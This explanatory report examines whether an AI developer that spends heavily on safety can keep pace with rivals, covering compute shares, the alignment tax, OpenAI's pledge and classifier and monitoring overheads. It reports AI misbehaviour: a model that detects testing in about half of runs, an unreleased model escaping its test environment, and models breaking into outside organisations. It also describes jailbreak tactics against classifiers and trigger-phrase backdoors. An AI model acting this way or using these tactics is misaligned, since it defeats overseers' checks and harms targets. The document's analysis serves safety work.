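# Can a developer that spends heavily on AI safety keep up with a rival that does not?

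## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level reached so far. What they can do depends heavily on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train, study and run their models. Some of that compute goes to safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous behaviour. Developers differ in how much they spend on this research, and those that spend more have less compute left for everything else.

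Suppose two developers have 100 units of compute each. One gives 50 units to research that makes its models more capable, 45 to serving customers and 5 to safety research. Its rival gives nothing to safety and puts those 5 units into capability research, for a total of 55, a tenth more than the first developer. The 50, 45 and 5 come from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how a developer divides its compute. Gan assumed these figures rather than measured them, but they are good enough to show where the compute for safety comes from.

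### Three uses for the same chips

Serving customers requires inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, write code or do other paid work. Capability research produces the next, stronger models. It includes large training runs and many smaller experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress in AI software as trying ideas to see which ones work. This takes researchers to come up with ideas and compute to test them, so a shortage of either limits progress.

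Safety research needs compute for the same reason. To find out whether a training method makes a model more honest, researchers have to train models with and without it and compare them on tests, and the results are most informative when those models are about as capable as the ones on sale. Developers therefore sometimes promise compute for safety, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems.

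While a chip runs a safety experiment, it can't serve customers or help develop the next model. This matters mainly when chips are scarce, as they are at Anthropic according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. It told investors that it runs all its compute as one shared resource and that customers want more than it can supply. It also can't add capacity quickly, since it was buying 12 to 18 months ahead. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, though. Gan points out that, according to the same filing, Anthropic's equipment may suit it poorly if its needs change.

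A developer that wants more compute for safety has to take it from serving customers or from capability research. If it takes the compute from customers, it loses sales, but new capabilities still arrive on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays the next model, though customers notice nothing at first. In one of Gan's main cases, safety rises from 5 to nearly 15 percent of compute, and the whole increase comes from customers, whose share falls to about 35 percent. Gan treats the total stock of compute as given because developers buy it long before they use it. That is reasonable for a year or two, but over a longer period lost sales would also shrink the next purchase of chips, so taking compute from customers would begin to slow capability research as well.

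The three-way division is also simpler than real accounts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, proposes that developers publish how they use their compute. Its made-up example has five headings: serving customers, classifiers that watch for misuse, capability research, other research, and idle machines. It also marks off customer traffic that feeds back into training. The border between safety and capability is the hardest to draw, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capability at all as capability compute. Anthropic uses a looser rule, counting work as capability when it advances both goals equally, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An experiment that mostly serves safety but helps capability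 a little would therefore presumably count as safety at Anthropic and as capability for Dean and Larsen.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra money, developer time, compute and lost performance involved in building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one of the same kind. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* notes that the word "tax" can mislead, because much of this is not money.

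If there is no tax, an aligned system does everything an unaligned one can at the same price, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is prohibitive, aligning the system makes it useless, and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. The actual tax very probably lies between these extremes, if only because having people check a system's work is slower and more expensive than not checking it.

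Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turn the space between the extremes into a number. In their model of competing developers, the safety *s* that a developer achieves depends on the compute *X* it gives to safety and on the performance *p* of its system:

$$s = \frac{A\,X^{\alpha}}{p^{\theta}}$$

Here *A* is the developer's efficiency at producing safety, α is how well safety scales with compute, and θ is the size of the tax. Jensen and colleagues use an α of one half for illustration. At that value, a developer that wants to double performance without becoming less safe needs four times as much safety compute if θ is 1, twice as much if θ is one half, and no more if θ is zero. A negative θ means that better systems are also easier to make safe, which Jensen and colleagues suggest may happen where buyers only want safe products, as with self-driving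 cars. They explore values of θ but do not estimate one, and they say that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

According to LessWrong, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax: paying it and reducing it. Paying it requires developers or governments that are willing to do so. An entry on the EA Forum mentions two ways to bring that about: persuading individual developers, or helping a group of them to coordinate. Reducing the tax means either advancing the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align or making the existing kinds easier to align. A developer that funds safety research does some of each. It spends compute now on methods that may make later safe models cheaper to build, and if it publishes those methods, its rival can benefit from them too.

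The kind of burden that safety work puts on a developer matters a good deal when a rival does not bear it. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His examples are from the era of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E 2, so the figures are out of date, but the categories still apply.

A **performance tax** is how much worse an aligned model does at some task than the unaligned one would. Leike proposes to measure it by the extra compute the aligned model needs per run to close the gap. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. If it writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 percent by the same reckoning (Leike puts it at 40, which counts all four answers as extra). OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses.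 Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and more people adopted them, though Leike concedes that other differences between the products may explain this. The tax can also be negative. People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger without that training.

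**Development taxes** are the initial cost of aligning a model, in researchers, compute and payments to the people who rate its answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of that would not rise with model size, so it would be a smaller share of a larger model's development cost, although he expected developers to put more effort into aligning larger models anyway. Compute for safety research is mainly a development tax.

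The **time-to-deployment tax** is the wait between having a trained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. The wait was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time Leike wrote, because his team could reuse data and code. He did not expect it to keep shrinking, since models that do work too hard for people to judge will need new methods. In a recent case, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

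Leike thought that a performance tax of even 10 percent might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, because its customers can easily switch to a competitor. The same tax hardly matters when the developer uses the model internally for safety research. Suppose that research would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model if an unaligned AI did it. A tax of 1,000 percent would raise the cost to 11 percent, which is a lot of money but would not drive customers away.

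### What it would mean to succeed

"Can a developer that spends heavily on safety succeed?" can mean three things. It can ask whether the research will make the developer's own models safe. It can also ask whether the developer will stay competitive, which means keeping its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that these groups drift towards whoever releases the better model. Finally, it can ask whether the world will stay safe even though a careless rival exists. People often argue as if these outcomes came together, but they don't have to.

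A developer can make its models safe but lose the market if that work delays them or makes them awkward to use. It can also stay at the front of the field without knowing whether its models are safe. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests for its model Astra. About half the time, the model detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence that it was safe. OpenAI released Astra after the testers reported that they could not say whether it was safe.

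Whether the world is safe also depends on the rival's models, and Jensen and colleagues model this in two ways, with very different results. In their base case, each developer carries its own risk of causing a disaster. Suppose the careful developer's models have a 99 percent chance of causing none and the rival's have a 50 percent chance. The chance that neither causes one is 0.99 × 0.50, just under one half, no matter who is ahead. In their alternative case, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If the careful developer has an 80 percent chance of winning, the world's chance of avoiding a disaster is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.50, or about 89 percent. If it has a 20 percent chance of winning, the figure drops to about 60 percent. Staying competitive therefore greatly improves the odds of avoiding a disaster in the alternative case but doesn't change them in the base case. The incidents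 of 2026 look more like the base case, since KTVU lists break-ins at outside organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which cannot all have been in the lead. But those incidents were minor compared with the disasters in the model, and a catastrophe might well require the strongest system of the day.

The world can also end up safe when the spender has fallen behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long argued for a Race to the Top, in which a company shows that careful practice is possible and its competitors copy it because recruits and customers ask for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that this works best when the company leads but still works to some extent when it trails, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company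 racing towards superintelligence to set an example draws others into that race as well as the Race to the Top. He thinks this is not worth it if the example falls well short of safe. The world might even stay safe if the spender's research failed altogether, because the danger was smaller than feared or another laboratory found a method that worked.

### The order of the judgement

To judge a particular case, someone has to work through six steps.

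1. Count the compute, which means the safety share (the fraction of all the developer's compute that goes to safety research) and the overhead (the extra compute that a safeguard adds each time a model runs, as a percentage of the cost of running it without).
2. Convert that compute into delay, the number of months by which the developer reaches a given capability later than it otherwise would.
3. Compare the delay with the lead, the number of months by which the developer is ahead of its closest rival, and ask whether a lead of that size gives a decisive advantage, one that rivals can no longer overcome or resist.
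4. Estimate the productivity of the safety research: how far a given amount of it lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet.
5. Count what the rival loses by skipping safety, since an unsafe model can cost its developer customers and time.
6. Predict how the rival responds, for which economists have built models of AI races.

Each step in answering the question yields an amount, often a rough one, and any of these amounts can change the answer. In Gan's model, going from the first AI that can automate coding to one that outdoes the top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. A developer that halves the share of compute it gives to capability research finishes 4.1 months late. With a six-month lead over a rival that never slows, it would still finish first. But Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the stock of compute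 stayed fixed, the same cut would delay the developer by 7.5 months, and the rival would finish first. A plain yes or no therefore depends on assumptions about the growth of compute, the size of the lead and the value of the safety gained.

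## Counting the compute spent on safety research

Some safety projects need only a few people and a laptop, while others need as many chips as training a model. The share of its compute that a developer spends on safety therefore depends on the kinds of project it runs as well as on how many researchers it employs.

### Which safety work needs a lot of compute

Interpretability research takes little compute on small models and a lot on large ones. In one common method, researchers run a model over a great deal of text and record the numbers that pass between its layers. They then train a second network to break those numbers down into patterns that people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. They need the full model to make the recordings and usually a separate second network for each layer, so the compute needed rises with the size of the model and with how much of it they study. Once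 the recordings exist, simpler questions take little compute, such as training a small classifier to predict from them whether an answer is honest.

Tests for dangerous behaviour get expensive through repetition, because some of the worst behaviours are rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For that chance to reach 95 percent, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *p*. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs to catch, and a run may be an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) working for hours. The rates that matter can be even lower. In August 2026 Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its research agents, according to Soni, and testers would need about 140,000 decisions to catch something that rare. Red-teaming, in which people or other models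 deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, takes even more compute when the attacker is also a large model.

Researchers also train test models with known faults, such as misbehaving only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and check whether their methods can find the fault. Adding a fault to a finished model takes fairly little compute because it needs only a little extra training. Learning whether a fault arises by itself in ordinary training takes much more, since researchers have to repeat much of that training, often several times with one thing changed.

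AI agents can now run some of these experiments themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents worked on one safety problem and got much further than two human researchers. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every half minute in the first half of 2026, when its bill was $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But agents can work around the clock, and a developer can run as many as its chips allow. A thousand agents working all year at the same hourly cost would use about $200 million of compute, a little over 1 percent of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its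 early 2026 rate.

Other safety work needs almost no compute, such as working out how a model could cause a disaster, writing the rules it should follow and reading records of what it did. One person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, an 84-page set of guidelines for its model Claude, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. This is weak evidence for the columnist's view that Anthropic invests too little in safety, because a document like this doesn't need a large team, and most of the compute goes into training the model to follow it and testing whether it does.

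### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The best-known figure for safety compute comes from a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Many people took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece by Shapira from the same month, described it as 20 percent of the company's compute for the new team.

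OpenAI actually promised much less, since its pledge leaves out any compute it secured later and lets it spread the spending over four years without a schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said that nobody told the team how to calculate the amount. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

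These readings give very different results once OpenAI's compute grows. The table shows what share of the compute in use each year would go to safety under each reading. For easy arithmetic, it assumes that OpenAI's total compute doubles every year and that the compute secured by July 2023 equals the first year's total.

| How OpenAI spends the promised compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
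|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise with little more than 1 percent of its compute over the four years. If its compute grew faster than this, the share would be even smaller.

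Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the Superalignment team never got close to 20 percent of the 2023 amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly after he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, while another said it had been there from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team, by then about 25 people, days after Leike left.

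In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker article *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If the team's chips were half as fast as OpenAI's average chip, 2 percent of the chips would have done only 1 percent of the computing. A share of 1 to 2 percent is far below what the team would have received in its first year if OpenAI had provided the compute in equal yearly amounts. It is about what the team would have received if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, though Kahn's sources describe no such plan.

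In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured by July 2023 to AI safety over several years. It said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still upholding it. The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI had offered the compute for aligning superintelligence, called the new team its main bet, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But in the letter OpenAI also widened the purpose to AI safety in general, which could include filters on current products or tests for misuse. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still claim that it has time to meet the commitment. Even on its own reading, it left the team it had called its main bet short of chips, and Kahn's sources give no sign that other work on superintelligence used the compute that team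 did not get.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved more compute to safety in the summer of 2026, when it paused training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Altman told Heath that a "significant amount" of compute and many researchers had moved to alignment research and monitoring, according to The Deep View. The move may well have been large, but we can't calculate the share of compute that went to safety without knowing what OpenAI was spending before.

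Anthropic reported that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026, went to safety. For AI-driven research, the figure was about 12 percent, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If the total includes AI-driven research, safety's share of the remaining compute must have been below 6 percent. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of the total, safety's share of the rest would have been about 4 percent.

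Customers used less than a third of Anthropic's compute. If the rest went to research and development, the 6 percent of it used for safety research was between 4 and 6 percent of the company's total compute, so Gan's assumed figure of 5 percent looks realistic for Anthropic. Safety research would then have cost roughly $360 million to $540 million for the six months. This estimate assumes that one July week was typical of the half-year before it and that spending is in proportion to chip use.

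The draft of Anthropic's share prospectus contained no figure for spending on safety research, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. Anthropic warned in the draft that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the public version in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic has reason to make its safety work look large to the public and affordable to investors.

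Without compute figures, outsiders have counted safety staff instead. The Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the developers how many staff worked on safety, and when they declined to say, she commissioned an estimate from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. It attributed 119 of them to Anthropic.

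Three of the developers said the estimates were too low but again gave no numbers, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that it does not keep safety in a separate department and that the count "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. This is plausible because many employees have vague titles such as "member of technical staff". Glass.ai tried to allow for this by including people with generic titles, as well as temporary fellows and outsiders who had taken part in bug bounty schemes, which pay people for finding faults. Its count may therefore include some people who do little safety work and miss others who do a lot.

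Reorganisations make safety staff harder to count. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that when OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, it moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm. An outsider could no longer find them by looking for a safety team, even if they carried on with the same work.

Even a correct staff count would be a poor guide to compute. A researcher who trains large models may use thousands of times as many chips as one who writes rules of conduct. Agents, whose work does not appear on LinkedIn, further weaken the link between staff and compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and about 30,000 agents at work on its main research platform at any one time in August.

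### How the same compute can give different shares

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, 40 for customers and 60 for research and development. Of those 60, it spends 3 on alignment and interpretability, 2 on tests for dangerous behaviour, 3 on training methods that make models both safer and more useful, and 4 on monitoring its own research agents. Its safety share could be any of these figures:

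| What counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability only | 3% | 5% |
| The above plus tests for dangerous behaviour | 5% | 8% |
| The above plus methods that also improve capability | 8% | 13% |
| The above plus monitoring of its own agents | 12% | 20% |

The developer could truthfully announce a safety share of 3 percent or 20 percent without changing how it uses its chips, and real announcements are just as ambiguous. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI's post about the August pause, lists three kinds of stronger safeguards: securing its research environments, monitoring chains of thought (the reasoning that models write out before they answer or act) and alignment research. Only alignment research clearly belongs in the safety share. Monitoring is overhead, and The Next Web's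 *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. That figure is unrelated to the 20 percent OpenAI promised in 2023.

Research that serves both safety and capability is harder to classify because it requires judgement about each project. Anthropic calls its 6 percent figure conservative because of its rule for such projects, but the figure could be too high under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule. Under either rule, a developer that wants to look careful has a reason to present a project on following instructions as alignment, and one that has agreed to limit its capability research has an even stronger reason.

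Safety's share of compute also depends on the total and the period used to calculate it. If safety research uses a steady 5 units a week, its share is 10 percent in an ordinary week, when all research and development uses 50 units. During a large training run, when the total rises to 100 units a week, the share drops to 5 percent. A single week can therefore overstate or understate safety's usual share, depending on what the developer was training.

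Details get lost when others repeat the numbers. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. The percentages are correct, but they are shares of research compute, not of all the company's computing, and Anthropic had reported them for safety work in general, not just monitoring.

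### What an auditor would need to see

Nobody outside these companies has been able to check such figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that what outsiders know about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The same is true of compute for safety research. An auditor would have to start with records of each job run on the developer's chips, showing which project ran it, how many chips it used, of what kind and for how long. Developers probably have much of this already. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), so the company must keep some record of who gets what. Records of refused requests would also be useful, because they show whether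 safety researchers lacked compute or didn't need more.

The auditor would also need the developer's written rules for what counts as safety, and the right to classify jobs independently. Checking every job would take too long, but a random sample can work if each job's chance of selection is proportional to the compute it used. If the true safety share is 6 percent, a sample of 400 jobs will usually give an estimate within about 2.3 percentage points of it. That is enough to tell 6 percent from 12 but not from 5. To get within half a point, the auditor would have to classify nearly 9,000 jobs. Some projects serve both safety and other goals, and a larger sample wouldn't resolve how to count them, so the auditor should report the share under both a strict rule and a loose one.

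The records have to cover all of the developer's chips, or the developer could leave out a data centre full of capability research. An auditor can compare the records with cloud bills, equipment leases and electricity use. If the company reports its spending on compute, as Anthropic does, the auditor can also check whether the recorded jobs add up to roughly that amount. The records should cover the whole year, so that the developer can't pick a week when it did more safety research than usual.

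In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether this speeds up capabilities more than safety. One is the capital share of research spending, roughly the part that goes to things like compute rather than staff. If that share rises, staff counts like Glass.ai's become less informative, and an auditor has to track the work of AI agents separately.

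Anthropic has promised part of this access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures such as how the company divides its compute. The evaluators are to have access to internal systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This will be enough to check the share of compute spent on safety only if those teams can see the records of individual jobs. If the teams see only totals for safety and capability, the evaluators will be able to check Anthropic's arithmetic but not how it classified the jobs.

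## Counting what safeguards add to the cost of a model

A developer can cut its safety research in any quarter without changing its products. Safeguards are harder to cut because they are part of every model and every answer. Many also cost more as sales grow, since each new request has to be checked. Others add little to the compute budget but make the model worse at some tasks.

### Checking requests and answers

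A common safeguard is a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. An input classifier checks the customer's request. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. It has to work token by token because customers read the answer as it appears, so a check at the end would come too late. Both classifiers are usually language models themselves, so each request runs three models instead of one.

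*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The researchers wrote rules on what the model may help with. The rules allowed explaining school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then produced examples of both allowed and forbidden content, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, 86 percent of jailbreaks worked without the classifiers and fewer than 5 percent worked with them.

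Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers add 23.7 percent to inference compute and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. They estimated the compute figure from a random sample of customer requests, using an estimated cost per token and assuming that the classifiers ran efficiently. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it rests on about 19 extra refusals, and the true rise could plausibly be 0.2 points or 0.5. It also depends on how much the classifiers' rules cover. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, classifiers built with the same method wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of requests.

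The best-known result from this work is for a prototype that outsiders attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a product anyone could sell. The attackers never specifically targeted the cheaper version, which adds 23.7 percent to running costs.

### The successor at about 1 percent

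The 2025 classifiers were vulnerable because they checked requests and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across a computer program, or have the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that neither the request nor the answer looked suspicious on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This stopped more attacks but used 50% more compute.

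They then cut the added computation in two steps. First, a small classifier reads every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to a larger classifier. Second, a probe replaces the small classifier. A probe is a simple formula that turns the numbers passing between the guarded model's layers into a score for harm. It needs little extra computation because the model has already produced those numbers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

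| System | Compute for checking (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

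These figures compare the systems with one another, not with the model they guard. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at about 1 percent for traffic on Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute, so if Opus 4 took five times as much compute per answer as Sonnet 4.5, 1 percent on Opus would be 5 percent on Sonnet. Taking 3.5 percent of the original 23.7 percent overhead gives a lower estimate of 0.8 percent, though the older pair in the table used a smaller output classifier than the 2025 system did. For a mid-sized model, the overhead could be anything from just under 1 percent to about 5 percent, which is still far below 23.7 percent.

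The announcement also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the like-for-like drop is about a third. The 0.38 came from a different model, a different sample of customers and narrower rules. Cunningham and colleagues measured the older pair's refusal rate at 0.073 percent. Refusals rose slightly when the probe was added.

The protection has probably improved too, though the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. If the rate had not changed, they would have expected to find three or four, and would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. Anthropic seems to have made the safeguard much cheaper without making it weaker.

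### Safeguards that cost more

OpenAI checks some content with Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons from a written policy to decide whether a text or image breaks it. Staff can change the policy without retraining the model. An ordinary classifier learns its rules from thousands of labelled examples, so the developer has to retrain it whenever the rules change. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total compute in some recent launches.

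The 16 percent figure is a maximum. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute for checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the real risks are. "Total compute" presumably means the compute for running the new product, since 16 percent of all OpenAI's compute would be enormous. On that reading, checking used 16 units of compute for every 84 used by the rest, an overhead of 19 percent. To limit the overhead, OpenAI has small classifiers pick out sensitive topics such as biology first, and it checks some content after the customer has received it. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than models that reason from the policy, so part of the benefit of the extra compute is flexibility.

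Monitoring agents is expensive as well. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 costs about 20 percent as much as the inference it covers, even though it starts with cheap detectors that read the model's internal activity. When these flag something, automated investigators review the agent's actions, its reasoning and everything that led up to them, looking for break-ins, stolen data or attempts to disable safeguards. OpenAI says the cost varies a lot between workloads.

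OpenAI has expanded its monitoring quickly. In August it required monitoring for training and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all uses of Astra with tools. By the time customers got Astra in September, OpenAI was monitoring their tool use too, "with significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends monitoring to frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company. When The Next Web covered the August version, OpenAI had not disclosed what share of its total compute it was monitoring. If monitored inference took 40 percent of the total, monitoring would add 8 percent to the company's compute.

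### What safeguards add to training

Monitoring also makes training more expensive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well, and the attempts are inference. If they took 70 percent of a run's compute and monitoring added 20 percent to that share, the whole run would need 14 percent more compute. OpenAI also had to move its training into more isolated environments after the summer's incidents. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the move, much of it from waiting rather than computing.

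A developer can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers did this and then tried to teach the models that material through further training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Filtering the data matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, but the researchers think it could also help developers that keep their models private.

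Filtering the training data should take little compute compared with training. Running a model on a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and training on the same token takes about six. A filter a tenth the size of the new model would therefore add about 3 percent to the compute needed for training if it read every token once. If a simple word search ruled out nine documents in ten first, the filter would add about 0.3 percent. The developer can also reuse the filtered text for its next model. The larger risk is removing too much, such as ordinary biology that paying customers need, which would make the model perform worse.

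The cost of safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests, is harder to estimate. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost at most a fifth as much to develop as GPT-3, but that figure is out of date and covers more than compute. More recent research has mostly measured how this training affects a model's abilities rather than its cost.

### Whether safety training makes models reason worse

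The clearest evidence that safety training can reduce a model's abilities comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (2025), researchers first trained a model to reason, which made it better at reasoning but less safe. They then gave it safety training, which restored its safety but took away some of its reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that, of the two sets of safety examples the researchers tried, the one that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

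The survey defines the safety tax as something that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which settles the question in advance. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) has a better definition:

$$\Delta_r = J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$$

Here *J* is the model's score on reasoning tasks, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the same model afterwards. The tax is the size of the difference if it is negative, and zero otherwise.

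Alignment training may leave a model's performance unchanged or even improve it. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that the first InstructGPT did worse than its base model on some tests of translation and question answering, and that OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary training text into the fine-tuning. It also reports that fine-tuning for alignment sometimes raised scores on several benchmarks. Those were older models that did not reason at length, so these results can't show that the loss in reasoning models is avoidable.

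Several research groups have tried to avoid the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists some of their methods, such as training on safety examples with shorter reasoning, or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. The method in *SAVeR²* selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for safe answers that a program can verify. Averaging the parameters of several versions of a model has also helped. According to the survey, some of the best of these methods still caused a slight loss.

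Frontier developers may lose less capability than these experiments suggest. The researchers added safety training as a separate final stage, after the model had learned to reason. A developer that controls the whole training process can include safety throughout, and OpenAI now applies its alignment methods at more stages of reinforcement learning. But capability benchmarks don't count the legitimate customer requests that a model refuses, so a model could score as well as before and still be less useful.

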